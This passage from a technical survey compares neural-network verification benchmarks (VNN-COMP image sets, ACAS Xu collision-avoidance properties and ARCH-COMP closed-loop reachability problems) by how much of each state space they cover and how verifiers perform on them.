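The filter caused a different problem on the vision transformers. ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales, answered unsat on all 200 instances, usually in a little over a second. α,β-CROWN proved 123, and nobody found a counterexample to any. ACT's answers may all be correct, but a program that always printed "unsat" would have earned the same score. The proposers warn that this set may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT's result also cut α,β-CROWN's score on this benchmark from 100 to 61.5, because each benchmark's scores are relative to the best tool.

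Proposers can also adjust the radius instead of discarding photographs. For the 2022 benchmark OVAL21, they searched for two radii for each photograph: the one at which an attack starts to succeed and the one at which simple bounds stop giving a proof. They then set the radius two-thirds of the way from the smaller value to the larger. This gives challenging instances, but the radius is then unrelated to what the classifier will meet in use. Shrinking a controller's domain until the verifier can handle it would be harder to defend.

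### Large networks, small sets

The image networks are far larger than the networks in the control sets, as the 2026 overview shows.

| Benchmark | Instances | Inputs | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 3,072 | 2.5 to 3.8 million |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 9,408 | 3.6 million |
| Vision transformers | 200 | 3,072 | 68,000 to 76,000 |
| cersyve | 12 | 2 to 6 | 1,000 to 4,000 |
| LSNC-ReLU | 80 | 6 | 275 |

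(The 2022 report lists four times as many parameters for the same residual networks. A parameter usually takes four bytes, so those figures may be file sizes.)

The input sets differ in the opposite direction. A ball of radius 2/255, a common choice for CIFAR-10, lets each value vary over a range 4/255 wide, or about 1.6% of the scale. If the range doesn't run past black or white, the ball's share of pixel space is

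$$\left(\frac{4}{255}\right)^{3072} \approx 10^{-5543}.$$

With a radius of 1/255 the share is about $10^{-6468}$. Balls around ten thousand test photographs would raise either exponent by at most four.

Volume is a bad measure of difficulty, so these numbers don't show that image verification is trivial compared with a proof over a whole domain. The share is tiny mostly because images have so many dimensions. A box that covers 99% of every pixel's range fills only about $4 \times 10^{-14}$ of pixel space, while a box that covers just 1.6% of each range in the pendulum's two-dimensional state space fills one part in 4,000.

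How far the neurons' inputs can move matters more to a verifier, and small changes add up over many dimensions. If a neuron has weights $w_i$ and each pixel value can change by up to $\varepsilon$, the neuron's input can change by up to $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. With 3,072 weights of size 0.05 and a radius of 2/255, the input can move by 1.2 either way, which could easily make the neuron unstable. In the pendulum's ball of radius 0.01, $v$ moved by only 0.015.

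A whole domain can also be easy to verify, so the smaller volumes of the image sets do not mean that they are easier. The hand-made pendulum controller needed only two boxes, and a network that always outputs zero needs no splitting. In the 2026 results, α,β-CROWN took less than three seconds for each cersyve proof, but left 40 CIFAR-100 instances unsolved after 100 seconds each.

### Why photographs call for a local question

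The cersyve proposers object to small sets around data points and name MNIST and CIFAR among their examples. Image benchmarks do use such sets, but it would be unfair to criticise them for it. Almost every point in pixel space is coloured static, which has no correct label, so nobody could specify what the classifier should output there. Near a photograph of a truck, the correct label is clear, because changing each pixel by one brightness step still leaves a truck. The test set provides the correct label for the image at the centre of each set, and the set is small enough that the same label applies throughout.

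Local proofs have a weakness even for images, because the next photograph a classifier receives will almost certainly lie outside every ball that anyone has checked. They can still provide a statistical estimate. If a verifier proves robustness for 30% of a random test sample, about 30% of similar new photographs should be robust too, although this inference doesn't hold for a filtered sample. An estimate of this kind is often good enough for comparing classifiers.

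For a controller, an engineer can usually write down the required condition for the whole state space without labelled data. For a pendulum, every point in the rectangular domain is an angle and a speed that the pendulum could have, and the equation of motion gives the next state from any of them. The closed loop also makes rare failures harder to dismiss. A pocket of bad states that fills a millionth of the domain hardly affects a percentage score, but the controller's own actions may steer the pendulum into it.

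A whole-domain property can be stricter than safety requires, because the closed loop will not reach every state in the box. Local robustness also has some use in control, for instance when an engineer wants to know whether sensor noise around a measured state could change the controller's action.

### Which skills carry over

Image benchmarks could still be useful here if the tools that do well on them also do well on control problems, and the top tools in the 2026 table do. In the per-benchmark results, the same two tools lead on both kinds of problem, apart from ACT's result on the transformers. Ladner and colleagues note that the best tools combine linear bound propagation on a GPU with branch and bound.

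The table counts only proofs, because simple attacks found many of the counterexamples. A zero means the tool entered but proved nothing, and a dash means it did not enter.

| Tool | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | Vision transformers | cersyve | LSNC-ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 127 | 139 | 123 | 6 | 68 |
| Vibecheck | 125 | 139 | 111 | 6 | 68 |
| NeuralSAT | 104 | 100 | 63 | 6 | 0 |
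| NNV | 93 | 80 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 88 | 75 | 70 | 5 | 0 |
| ACT | 35 | 0 | 200 | 3 | – |
| CORA | 0 | 0 | – | 5 | – |
| SuperSimple | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

α,β-CROWN had a home advantage on four of the five sets, since its own team proposed them all except cersyve. Vibecheck is better evidence that the skill transfers. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with an AI coding agent, and it matched α,β-CROWN on both control sets. It does use similar techniques, including optimised slopes, so the two tools are not a test of independent ideas.

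Below the top two tools, image results poorly predict results on controller benchmarks. CORA proved nothing on CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet but proved five of the six provable cersyve instances. NNV proved slightly more than PyRAT on both residual-network sets but far less on cersyve. NeuralSAT came third on CIFAR-100 but has no result on LSNC-ReLU, where only the top two tools proved anything.

Some of these gaps may exist because a tool couldn't read a benchmark's files, which looks the same in the table as having bounds that are too loose. NNV also has a mode for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees, and the results don't show which mode produced its image proofs. Cersyve has six provable instances, and three tools solved all of them, so it can't distinguish between those tools.

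Fast, tight computation of bounds is the most likely to transfer, because both kinds of problem need it. Kaulen and colleagues give one example, the α,β-CROWN team's clipping method, which works both when the verifier splits inputs and when it splits neurons. Fitting millions of parameters into memory doesn't help with a small controller. The search also transfers less well, since image sets mostly require splitting neurons and controllers mostly require splitting inputs. A tool can do well on CIFAR-100 without ever splitting an input, so its score doesn't measure how well it handles a wide domain.

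## How much of the state space do the aircraft collision-avoidance benchmarks cover?

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and a neural-network prototype of it has become one of the most widely used verification benchmarks. This benchmark is much closer to a control problem. Each network has only five inputs, all physical quantities with known ranges, so the benchmark's coverage of the state space is easy to calculate. For 40 of the 45 networks, the benchmark covers about 0.02% of the state space.

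### From a lookup table to 45 networks

The original controller was a lookup table. Its designers treated an encounter between two aircraft as a decision problem, solved it by dynamic programming, and stored a score for every possible advisory at every point of a grid. *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance* (Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues) puts the grid at 120 million points with five scores each, or 600 million numbers. The table takes up about 2 GB. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) explains that this size was a concern for certified avionics hardware, so engineers trained neural networks to approximate the table.

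Each of the 45 networks has 300 ReLU neurons, in six layers of 50, and about 13,300 weights and constants. Together they hold about 600,000 numbers, a thousandth as many as the table, and fit in less than 3 MB.

The five inputs describe an encounter from the point of view of the ownship, the aircraft that carries the system. The other aircraft is called the intruder.

- $\rho$ is the distance between them, in feet.
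- $\theta$ is the direction of the intruder, measured anticlockwise from the ownship's nose.
- $\psi$ is the intruder's heading relative to the ownship's.
- $v_{own}$ and $v_{int}$ are the two speeds, in feet per second.

A network returns a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. Weak turns are 1.5 degrees per second and strong turns are 3. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

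The choice of network also depends on the previous advisory and the time $\tau$ until the aircraft lose vertical separation. The previous advisory has five possible values, and the designers reduced $\tau$ to nine values between 0 and 100 seconds. Each combination has its own network, for a total of 45. For example, $N_{2,3}$ runs when the previous advisory was weak left and $\tau$ is about 5 seconds.

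### Ten properties and their share of the domain

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks, and VNN-COMP still uses them. Properties 1 to 4 are checked on all 45 networks and properties 5 to 10 on one network each, which makes 186 instances.

Measuring coverage also requires knowing the full domain. *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification* (Sheikhi and Bak, 2023) takes it from the ranges that the designers used to scale the inputs for training: distances from 0 to 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles), both angles from $-\pi$ to $\pi$, ownship speeds from 100 to 1,200 feet per second, and intruder speeds from 0 to 1,200 feet per second.

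Property 1 says that if the intruder is far away and much slower than the ownship, the score for clear of conflict is at most 1,500. In numbers, "far away" means $\rho \ge 55{,}947.691$, and the speeds must satisfy $v_{own} \ge 1145$ and $v_{int} \le 60$. The angles can take any value. The share of the domain is therefore

$$\frac{60760-55947.691}{60760}\times\frac{1200-1145}{1100}\times\frac{60}{1200} \approx 0.0792\times0.05\times0.05 \approx 0.0198\%,$$

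or about one part in 5,000. The table gives the same calculation for all ten properties, along with the results that Katz and colleagues obtained with their own verifier, also called Reluplex. Times for properties 1 to 4 are averages per network, leaving out timeouts.

| | Input set | Required output | Share of domain | Reluplex, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Far away, ownship very fast, intruder very slow | Clear-of-conflict score at most 1,500 | 1 in 5,000 | 41 proved (2.7 hours), 4 timeouts |
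| 2 | Same as property 1 | Clear of conflict is not the worst score | 1 in 5,000 | 1 proved, 35 violated (38 minutes) |
| 3 | 1,500 to 1,800 feet, straight ahead, approaching | Not clear of conflict | 1 in 40 million | 42 proved (11 minutes) |
| 4 | 1,500 to 1,800 feet, straight ahead, same heading, slower | Not clear of conflict | zero | 42 proved (5 minutes) |
| 5 | 250 to 400 feet, ahead to the left, approaching | Strong right | 1 in 176 million | proved (5.4 hours) |
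| 6 | Beyond 12,000 feet, opposite heading, not straight ahead | Clear of conflict | 1 in 2,000 | proved (50 hours) |
| 7 | Whole domain | No strong turn | all of it | timeout |
| 8 | Behind to the right, similar heading, both fairly fast | Clear of conflict or weak left | 1 in 920 | violated (11 hours) |
| 9 | 2,000 to 7,000 feet, ahead to the right, opposite heading, both slow | Strong left | 1 in 32 million | proved (28 hours) |
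| 10 | Beyond 36,000 feet, to the left or behind, opposite heading, both fast | Clear of conflict | 1 in 29,000 | proved (5.5 hours) |

Property 4 covers 0% of the state space by volume because it fixes the relative heading at exactly 0. A proof of the property doesn't apply if the relative heading differs from 0 by even a hundredth of a degree.

Of the 186 ACAS Xu instances, only property 7 covers the entire state space. The cersyve proposers, whose description Ladner and colleagues reproduce, include ACAS Xu among the benchmarks they criticize for partial coverage, and they are right about the other 185 instances. But property 7 applies to a single network, $N_{1,9}$, which runs when the last advisory was clear of conflict and the aircraft are about 100 seconds from losing vertical separation. It is also a weak requirement, since any advisory except a strong turn satisfies it.

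If the domain is counted once for each of the 45 networks, the ten properties cover about 2.2% of the total, and property 7 accounts for nearly all of that. Only five networks have any property beyond the first four. On each of the other 40, the properties cover only 0.02% of the domain.

### Does the small coverage matter?

Volume is a crude measure of difficulty here, as it was for images. Property 1 restricts the distance and the two speeds to narrow ranges but allows every angle, so many neurons can still switch between active and inactive. SuperSimple, the VNN-COMP baseline that never splits, could not prove property 1 on any of the 45 networks in 2026. Its 54 proofs on this benchmark must come mostly from properties 3 and 4, whose input sets are narrow in every direction. Reluplex's times on the single-network properties did not follow volume closely either. Property 9 took more than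 twice as long as property 8, although its input set is about 35,000 times smaller.

Those comparisons mix different networks and conditions. An experiment by Katz and colleagues isolates the effect of size better. They tested one ACAS Xu network at five arbitrary points, checking whether the advisory could change within each of five radii. For one point, Reluplex proved that it could not change within any of them. The proof took 6 seconds at a radius of 0.01, 221 seconds at 0.025, 1,331 at 0.05 and 14,560 (about four hours) at 0.1. Increasing the radius tenfold therefore made the proof take more than 2,000 times as long.

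The states that the properties leave out matter more for safety. Property 1 applies only when the ownship is flying at 780 miles per hour or more, which is faster than sound at sea level, and the intruder is flying at 40 or less. This is an unusual encounter for a drone. On most of the networks, no property covers more ordinary encounters, in which two aircraft fly at moderate speeds a few miles apart.

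This is defensible because collision avoidance calls for different advisories in different places, so a strong condition on the output can't apply everywhere. "Clear of conflict" is right when the intruder is distant but wrong when it is 1,500 feet ahead. To cover the whole domain with strong conditions, someone would have to specify the correct advisory for every encounter. The original table does this only at its grid points, and the network has to depart from it somewhere near the boundaries between advisories.

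Limited computing power is no longer a strong reason for covering so little of the state space, though. Hyperlyve listed every linear region of one ACAS Xu network in eight seconds, and a linear program can then check, in each region, any condition that compares scores with each other or with a threshold. The benchmark covers so little mainly because Katz and colleagues chose these ten properties when verifiers were far weaker, and the competition has kept them.

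### From days to seconds

In 2017, general-purpose solvers could hardly handle these networks. Katz and colleagues ran five of them on eight very simple queries, such as whether a particular score can exceed a constant, with a four-hour limit. Gurobi solved three, two others solved two each, and the other two solved none. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each.

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. It lets a neuron's output be temporarily inconsistent with its input, fixes these inconsistencies one at a time, and splits a neuron into its two cases only after fixing that neuron's inconsistencies five times. Splitting about 10% of the neurons was often enough to fix the rest. The finished runs on the ten properties still took about ten days of computing in total, and five instances timed out.

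The methods then improved quickly. By 2020, researchers were checking properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks, as in the comparison of exact methods in *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (2020). That year, Stanley Bak and three colleagues published a faster form of exact analysis, which the verifier nnenum builds on. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) reports that for properties 3 and 4, searching a single linear region was enough to identify the networks that violate them. For property 2, the search found most violations within 10,000 regions.

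Exact methods still lagged in some cases. In *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (2023), exact analysis of property 2 exceeded a 48-hour limit on three networks. In *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023), the limit was 116 seconds per instance, so that all 186 instances would fit into six hours.

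The 2026 competition used the same instances and the same limit. Three tools, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT, solved all 186 instances, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to 47. This included property 7, which they settled in under two minutes. PyRAT proved property 1 in one to three seconds per network, while Reluplex had needed hours. PyRAT was thousands of times faster, partly because of newer hardware, including a GPU.

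Nine of the 13 tools solved more than 95% of the ACAS Xu instances, so the benchmark is no longer useful for ranking the best verifiers. A tool can also score well without proving that the properties hold. SobolBox samples the network, searches for extreme outputs, and returns unsat if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these answers as unsound, but 115 of them were correct, and SobolBox scored 84.4 out of 100.

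Most of the 47 counterexamples are not faults in the controller. The majority violate property 2, and Katz and colleagues concluded that these violations were acceptable because the networks are meant to favour whatever they advised last. They also tested properties 3 and 4 on only 42 of the 45 networks. The three they left out are used when the last advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft have about a minute or more before they lose vertical separation, so staying on course may well be sensible. VNN-COMP includes these three networks, and any violations of properties 3 and 4 must come from them, since Reluplex proved both properties on the other 42. Katz and colleagues did treat the counterexample to property 8 as a real discrepancy with the lookup table, to be fixed by retraining.

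Researchers still have good reasons to use the benchmark. The networks come from an early prototype of a real avionics system and are small enough to run on a laptop. SuperSimple, which uses only an attack and a single round of bounds, solved 49.5% of the instances, so about half require more than that. The instances have also stayed the same for years, which is rare in this field and lets researchers compare a new method with old results. This makes the benchmark a good first test for a new tool such as n2v, which solved 63.4% of the instances when it first entered the competition in 2026.

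### What happens after the advisory

Each of the ten properties concerns a single run of a single network. The benchmark contains no equations of motion, so proving the properties doesn't show that the aircraft stay apart.

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022), Bak and Tran found that the aircraft do not always stay apart. They rounded the networks' inputs, which left a finite number of cases, and worked backwards from collisions. In one encounter they trace, the distance between the aircraft shrinks from about 4,200 feet to 1,800 in 11 seconds as $\tau$ counts down from 16 to 5. Control passes from $N_{3,5}$ to $N_{3,4}$, then to $N_{3,3}$, and finally to $N_{5,3}$ once the advisory changes from weak right to strong right. An open-loop property of a single network could not cover this sequence. The rounding alters the controller, though, and Sheikhi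 and Bak note that the approach may not suit systems with more inputs.

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues left the networks unchanged and built ten closed-loop tests. Both aircraft fly at the same altitude and at constant speed, so $\tau$ is 0 and the system switches among only five of the 45 networks. The tests include an intruder directly to the left, two tail chases and a head-on encounter in which the aircraft start 120,000 feet apart. The aircraft must never come within 500 feet of each other horizontally.

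To check a test, a tool starts from a set of positions and computes a set that contains every state the two aircraft could reach in the next two seconds. It converts this set into distances and angles, passes it through the current network, and finds which advisories could have the lowest score somewhere in the set. If there are several, it splits the set and follows each advisory separately with the matching network. Each step can create up to five branches, so ten steps could in theory produce almost ten million sequences. The initial set therefore has to be small enough that most of it receives the same advisory.

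Two tools, NNV and nnenum, proved safety in all ten tests. This is a stronger kind of result than anything in the open-loop benchmark, but it covers even less of the state space. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues give an example in which the initial position is uncertain by ±5,000 feet in one direction and ±200 feet in the other. (Sheikhi and Bak describe the uncertainty as only a few hundred feet, which fits the shorter side.) That rectangle is about 0.03% of a disc with a radius of 60,760 feet, and the speeds and initial headings are fixed, so the starting set has no volume in the full domain. An earlier paper by Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties*, reports that uncertainty in both directions made NNV run out of memory when the intruder chased the ownship from behind, so they varied only one. They say the tests are not meant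 to cover the whole state space.

Sheikhi and Bak tried to bridge that gap with eight closed-loop problems, T1 to T8, in which more and more variables vary. In T1 only the intruder's starting position varies. In T8 its heading and both aircraft's speeds also vary, over their full ranges, and the aircraft start just over 60,760 feet apart. Sheikhi and Bak also suggested harder versions with sensor noise, imprecise turns, delays of up to a quarter of a second, or a detailed model of an F-16 in place of the simple equations of motion.

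They judged T8 to be out of reach for the tools of 2023 and ran a million random simulations of each problem instead. With $\tau = 0$ and an intruder flying straight, 0.0008% of the T8 runs ended in a collision, or about eight in a million. When the intruder kept turning weakly to the right, the rate was 0.0599%, or about 600 in a million. (The paper labels the rates both as percentages and as collisions per million runs, but only percentages make sense, because a million runs cannot produce 0.0008 collisions.)

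Every collision in these simulations is a counterexample to T8's property, so the property is false for aircraft at the same altitude and no verifier can prove it. Finding a counterexample isn't very hard, since random sampling already does. The version with $\tau$ above 25 seconds looks more useful, because a million runs of T8 produced no collision there. That version might be true over the whole starting set, and a proof would need many of the other 40 networks as well.

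ARCH-COMP has a related closed-loop problem, VerticalCAS, whose networks advise climbs and descents instead of turns.

### The 2026 variants

VNN-COMP 2026 added two new sets based on ACAS Xu to its extended track, isomorphic_acasxu_2026 and monotonic_acasxu_2026. Each has 50 instances of about 100 seconds. Ladner and colleagues had not yet received descriptions of the sets when they published their report. Judging by their names, the first probably tests whether two networks behave alike, and the second whether a score always moves in one direction as an input grows. Both sets exist only in VNN-LIB 2.0, which fits this reading because that format, unlike the older one, can express properties that involve two networks or two runs of the same one.

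Such properties could suit large domains well, because requiring that two networks never differ by more than a small amount makes sense for every encounter and needs no map of correct advisories. Katz and colleagues tried something similar in 2017, checking whether a small change to the input could change the output by much at any point in the domain. The check required two copies of the network, which doubled the number of neurons, and Reluplex could complete it only on small networks. It is not clear from the report whether the 2026 instances cover the whole domain or only small parts of it.

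The tools' results differ more on the isomorphic set than on the original ACAS Xu instances. α,β-CROWN solved all 50 isomorphic instances, with 46 proofs and 4 counterexamples. PyRAT proved 40 but found none of the counterexamples, Vibecheck solved 38 and CORA solved 32. PyRAT, Vibecheck and CORA had each solved at least 98% of the original instances.

The monotonic set is much less informative. All 50 properties are false. Four tools found counterexamples to all 50, and CORA found 47. A tool can solve every instance with a good attack, so the set doesn't test whether a verifier can prove that a property holds.

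## Do closed-loop reachability benchmarks fill the gap?

Closed-loop benchmarks fill only part of the gap. They include the plant's motion, which the ten ACAS Xu properties leave out, but most start from a very small set of states and follow it for a few seconds. The main collection is the ARCH-COMP AINNCS suite. Its tools enclose the reachable set at each moment, and these enclosures tend to get looser with every step, which probably explains why the starting sets are so small.

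### How errors build up

In these benchmarks, the controller reads the state at fixed intervals and holds its action until the next reading. A reachability tool therefore works in rounds, as in the closed-loop ACAS Xu tests. In each round, it bounds the controller's output over the current set of states, then bounds where the plant can move before the next reading. The second bound becomes the current set for the next round. Both bounds have to overestimate rather than underestimate, so each new round starts from a set that already contains some states the system can't reach.

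The hand-made pendulum controller shows how quickly this can go wrong. If the angle and the speed both start between −0.1 and 0.1, the torque lies between −0.15 and 0.15. To find the highest speed after one step, a simple tool adds the highest current speed (0.1), the strongest pull of gravity (0.01) and the largest effect of the torque (0.06), which gives 0.17. But the torque is highest where the speed is lowest, so these extremes never occur together, and the true maximum is 0.11.

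A better tool treats the controller and plant as one function, which gives the correct 0.11. It still loses precision if it draws a new box around the result after each step, because the true set is slanted and doesn't fill the box. The table gives the ranges after ten steps, or half a second.

| Method | Angle | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| True range | ±0.08 | ±0.12 |
| Controller and plant together, new box after each step | ±0.17 | ±0.20 |
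| Torque first, then plant, new box after each step | ±0.48 | ±2.40 |

The true set shrinks towards the upright position, but the simplest method's enclosure passes one radian after 14 steps. The method therefore can't prove that the angle stays within one radian forever, even though it does with this controller.

In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) call the loss within a step one-step error and the loss from simplifying the set between steps multi-step error. They measured both on an aircraft steering along a taxiway, with its state space divided into a grid. Starting from one grid cell, an older method that bounds the controller separately found 55 cells reachable after two steps. Combining the controller and plant reduced this to 40, and analysing both steps as one network reduced it to 25.

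The competition's tools use richer shapes than boxes. CORA describes sets by polynomials in shared parameters, so it tracks how the variables depend on one another. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach enclose the plant's reachable states with Taylor models, which are polynomials plus an error interval, and CROWN-Reach combines these with linear bounds on the controller. When the enclosure is still too loose, the tools split the starting set into smaller boxes and analyze each one separately.

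### The 2026 suite

In *Verification of Closed-loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2019), Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues proposed the collection that grew into the suite, because researchers had no common set of closed-loop problems. They warned that simply joining a tool for plants to a tool for networks leads to "severe overestimation errors". One of their problems, an adaptive cruise control, is still in the suite with the same starting ranges. Their tool NNV took 305 seconds on it in 2019, while the four tools of 2026 took between 0.1 and 3.2 seconds.

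The 2026 edition reused all 12 benchmarks from the year before. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) listed five tools, and all but NNV returned in 2026. Their verdicts hardly changed, although JuliaReach became much faster on several problems. The controllers are small, and according to Sasaki and colleagues, none has more than 12 inputs, five hidden layers or a thousand neurons.

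The table covers five of the benchmarks. TORA is a cart on a spring that steadies itself by swinging a weight, and CartPole is a cart that balances a pole. VerticalCAS is a system related to ACAS Xu that issues climb and descend advisories.

| Benchmark | Starting set | Horizon | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORA, stay in a box | Four variables, each in a range 0.1 wide | 20 s | Proved by CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach |
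| TORA, reach a target (two controllers) | Four ranges, each 0.02 or 0.03 wide | 5 s | Proved by all four tools |
| Quadrotor | Six positions and velocities within ±0.4, six angles and rotation rates exactly 0 | 5 s | Proved by CORA and CROWN-Reach, unknown for JuliaReach |
| Spacecraft docking | Two positions from 70 to 106, two velocities within ±0.28 | 40 s | Unknown for CORA and JuliaReach |
| CartPole | Position and angle within ±0.1, their rates of change within ±0.05 | 10 s | Unknown for CROWN-Reach, proved by CORA for a smaller set |
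| VerticalCAS | Intruder 129 to 133 feet below, four exact descent rates | 10 s | 3 cases proved, 5 violated |

TORA's first property requires all four variables to stay between −2 and 2, and its starting set fills one part in 2.56 million of that box's volume. The quadrotor's starting set has no volume because it fixes six of the 12 variables. Across the suite, the time horizons range from 0.4 seconds for a double pendulum to 40 seconds for the docking spacecraft.

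VerticalCAS is the clearest case of a benchmark that covers little. Its property should hold for every acceleration the pilot might choose, but the organisers let tools assume that the pilot always chooses the middle of the permitted accelerations, or always the one that brings the aircraft closer to the intruder. The second strategy may not be the worst over ten steps, because it also affects later advisories. In the five violations, the two altitudes came within 100 feet of each other. These were not near-collisions, because the runs start 25 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation and end 15 seconds before it.

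Some verdicts depend on how a tool treats time. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved the single-pendulum property. But immrax assumes that the controller reacts continuously, and under that assumption a simulated run breaks the property. (For a problem about controlling a rigid body's orientation, the report's results table lists immrax's verdict as a violation, while the text describes a proof.)

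### What a wider starting set costs

The quadrotor's starting set varies six variables, each over a fairly wide range. CROWN-Reach split this set into 1,024 boxes and took 3,466 seconds, by far its longest run, though CORA needed only 33 seconds. JuliaReach could prove the property only for a set a hundredth as wide in each variable, which has a trillionth of the volume.

CORA's proof for CartPole covers 40% of the original range in each of four dimensions, or about 2.6% of the starting set. JuliaReach proved the docking property after halving both velocity ranges, which leaves a quarter of the set.

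CROWN-Reach proved TORA's first property in 2.9 seconds, using 12 boxes. By a rough calculation, covering the whole box from −2 to 2 at that rate would take about 85 days of computing. JuliaReach used 240 boxes and took 66 seconds, which scales to more than five years. These estimates assume that every part of the box is equally difficult. The property would also fail near some edges, because the cart can leave the box just as the pendulum leaves its rectangle. A useful whole-state-space question for TORA would therefore have to be which starting states are safe.

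How engineers train a controller can affect the difficulty of verification as much as the size of the starting set does. In one of the suite's benchmarks, a robot must drive around an obstacle using either an ordinary controller or one trained on whole sets of states instead of single points. CORA needed 412 seconds for the ordinary controller and 2.3 seconds for the set-trained one. CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 640 boxes for the first and 25 for the second.

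### Why docking and CartPole are hard

Sasaki and colleagues attribute CartPole's difficulty to its high control frequency. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times in ten seconds, while no other benchmark in the suite has more than 50 control steps. An enclosure that grew 1% too wide at each step would be 1.6 times too wide after 50 steps but 145 times after 500. The target is also very small, since the position and angle must stay within 0.001 of zero from eight seconds onwards, a hundredth of their starting range.

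The docking problem has simple, linear dynamics. The organisers attribute its difficulty to the property, which is the only nonlinear one in the suite. The spacecraft's speed must never exceed a limit that depends on its distance from the target:

$$\sqrt{\dot s_x^2 + \dot s_y^2} \;\le\; 0.2 + 0.002054\,\sqrt{s_x^2 + s_y^2}.$$

The starting set probably makes this even harder. At its nearest corner, where both positions are 70 and both velocities are 0.28, the speed is 0.396 and the limit is 0.403. Some trajectories start less than 2% below the limit, so even a slightly loose enclosure crosses it. When JuliaReach halved the velocity ranges, the highest starting speed fell to 0.198, which is below the limit at any distance.

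For future editions, the organisers would like larger networks, richer plant dynamics or more challenging properties. They don't mention wider starting sets, although "more challenging properties" could include them. They also want a standard file format. They currently share the plants as plain code and the properties as text, so each team has to translate both for its own tool.

### Covering a state space with cells

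Researchers had already proved closed-loop properties over whole state spaces by the time the suite began. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, divide the state space into small cells and work in three stages:

1. For each cell, an open-loop verifier finds every action that the network could choose somewhere in the cell.
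2. The equations of motion bound where those actions can take the system in one step, and the method links the cell to every cell that this region touches.
3. Starting from a chosen set of cells, the method follows the links step by step.

Julian and Kochenderfer first tried this on the mountain car, a standard exercise in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. In the 2019 benchmark collection's version, the car starts at rest within a short stretch of the valley. They instead started from every position and speed at once, using 341,523 cells. The set of reachable cells shrank until only the goal remained, which proves that the car reaches the top from any state.

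The verifier ReluVal handled all these cells in 73 seconds, while the older Reluplex took 16 hours. Testing 100 random points in each cell took longer than ReluVal and missed one possible action in one cell. Following the links took only a few seconds.

The proof still held when a disturbance could shift the car's control input by up to 0.25, a quarter of full power. In simulations with the worst disturbances, the car reached the goal for any disturbance below 0.5, so loose bounds kept the proof from covering roughly half of the controller's real tolerance.

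They then applied the method to VerticalCAS. The state space covered altitude differences of up to 3,000 feet either way, climb and descent rates of up to 2,500 feet per minute, 41 values of the time to lost separation and nine previous advisories. The competition's version covers a four-foot range of altitude differences. The analysis divided the space into 3.65 million cells and made 32.8 million verifier queries, which took 175 hours of processor time. Starting from every cell 40 seconds before the loss of horizontal separation, with no advisory yet in force, the aircraft were never within 100 feet of each other vertically when they lost horizontal separation.

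This guarantee depends heavily on the assumptions about the pilot and the intruder. It requires the intruder to fly level. If the pilot may accelerate at up to half of gravity, or may respond up to three seconds late, the enclosure includes a near-collision. A rule against reversing the advisory more than once restores the proof for the delayed pilot.

In *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021) replaced this yes-or-no answer with a bound on the probability of a near-collision. They also let the intruder climb or descend. Their method starts with a single cell and splits it only where the network could choose more than one action, so cells are small near the boundaries between advisories and large elsewhere. This took 11 minutes, compared with an estimated four and a half hours if all the cells were as small as the smallest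 ones.

It then splits cells further where a near-collision is likely. In a simplified version with the intruder descending at a fixed 90 feet per second, 340,000 cells gave an upper bound of 100%, which is useless. The bound fell to 3.05% with 8.9 million cells and to 2.68% with 12 million. A uniform grid at the finest resolution would have needed 236 million cells.

On the full problem, the method took about ten days on nine processor cores and gave a bound of 6.05% for any encounter that starts 40 seconds out. That is far too high for a real aircraft, but the analysis assumes a very poor pilot who accelerates the wrong way a fifth of the time after an advisory. The number of cells can multiply with each extra input, as the number of boxes does in branch and bound, so Katz and colleagues recommend the method only for controllers with few inputs.

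Dividing the state space into cells also brings back multi-step error. Cai and colleagues divided the state space of an emergency braking system into a 100 by 100 grid, with distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second. (The controller works from camera images, which a second network generates in place of the camera.) In one step of 0.05 seconds, a car in the slowest row of cells moves at most 1.5 centimetres. That is enough to touch the next cell, which is 60 centimetres long, and the method must then assume that the car could be anywhere in it. Over repeated steps, the enclosure reaches the obstacle. When it analysed one step at a time, the method could not prove any cell safe, even for a nearly stationary car 60 metres away.

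Analysing three steps at a time proved 2,669 cells safe. Simulations had found 3,463 unsafe ones, which left 3,868 undecided. Slowing the controller from 20 actions per second to five made it slightly worse at braking but cut the undecided share from 38.7% to 3.5%. The share fell because the car moves further in each step relative to the size of a cell.

### Branch and bound over the whole loop

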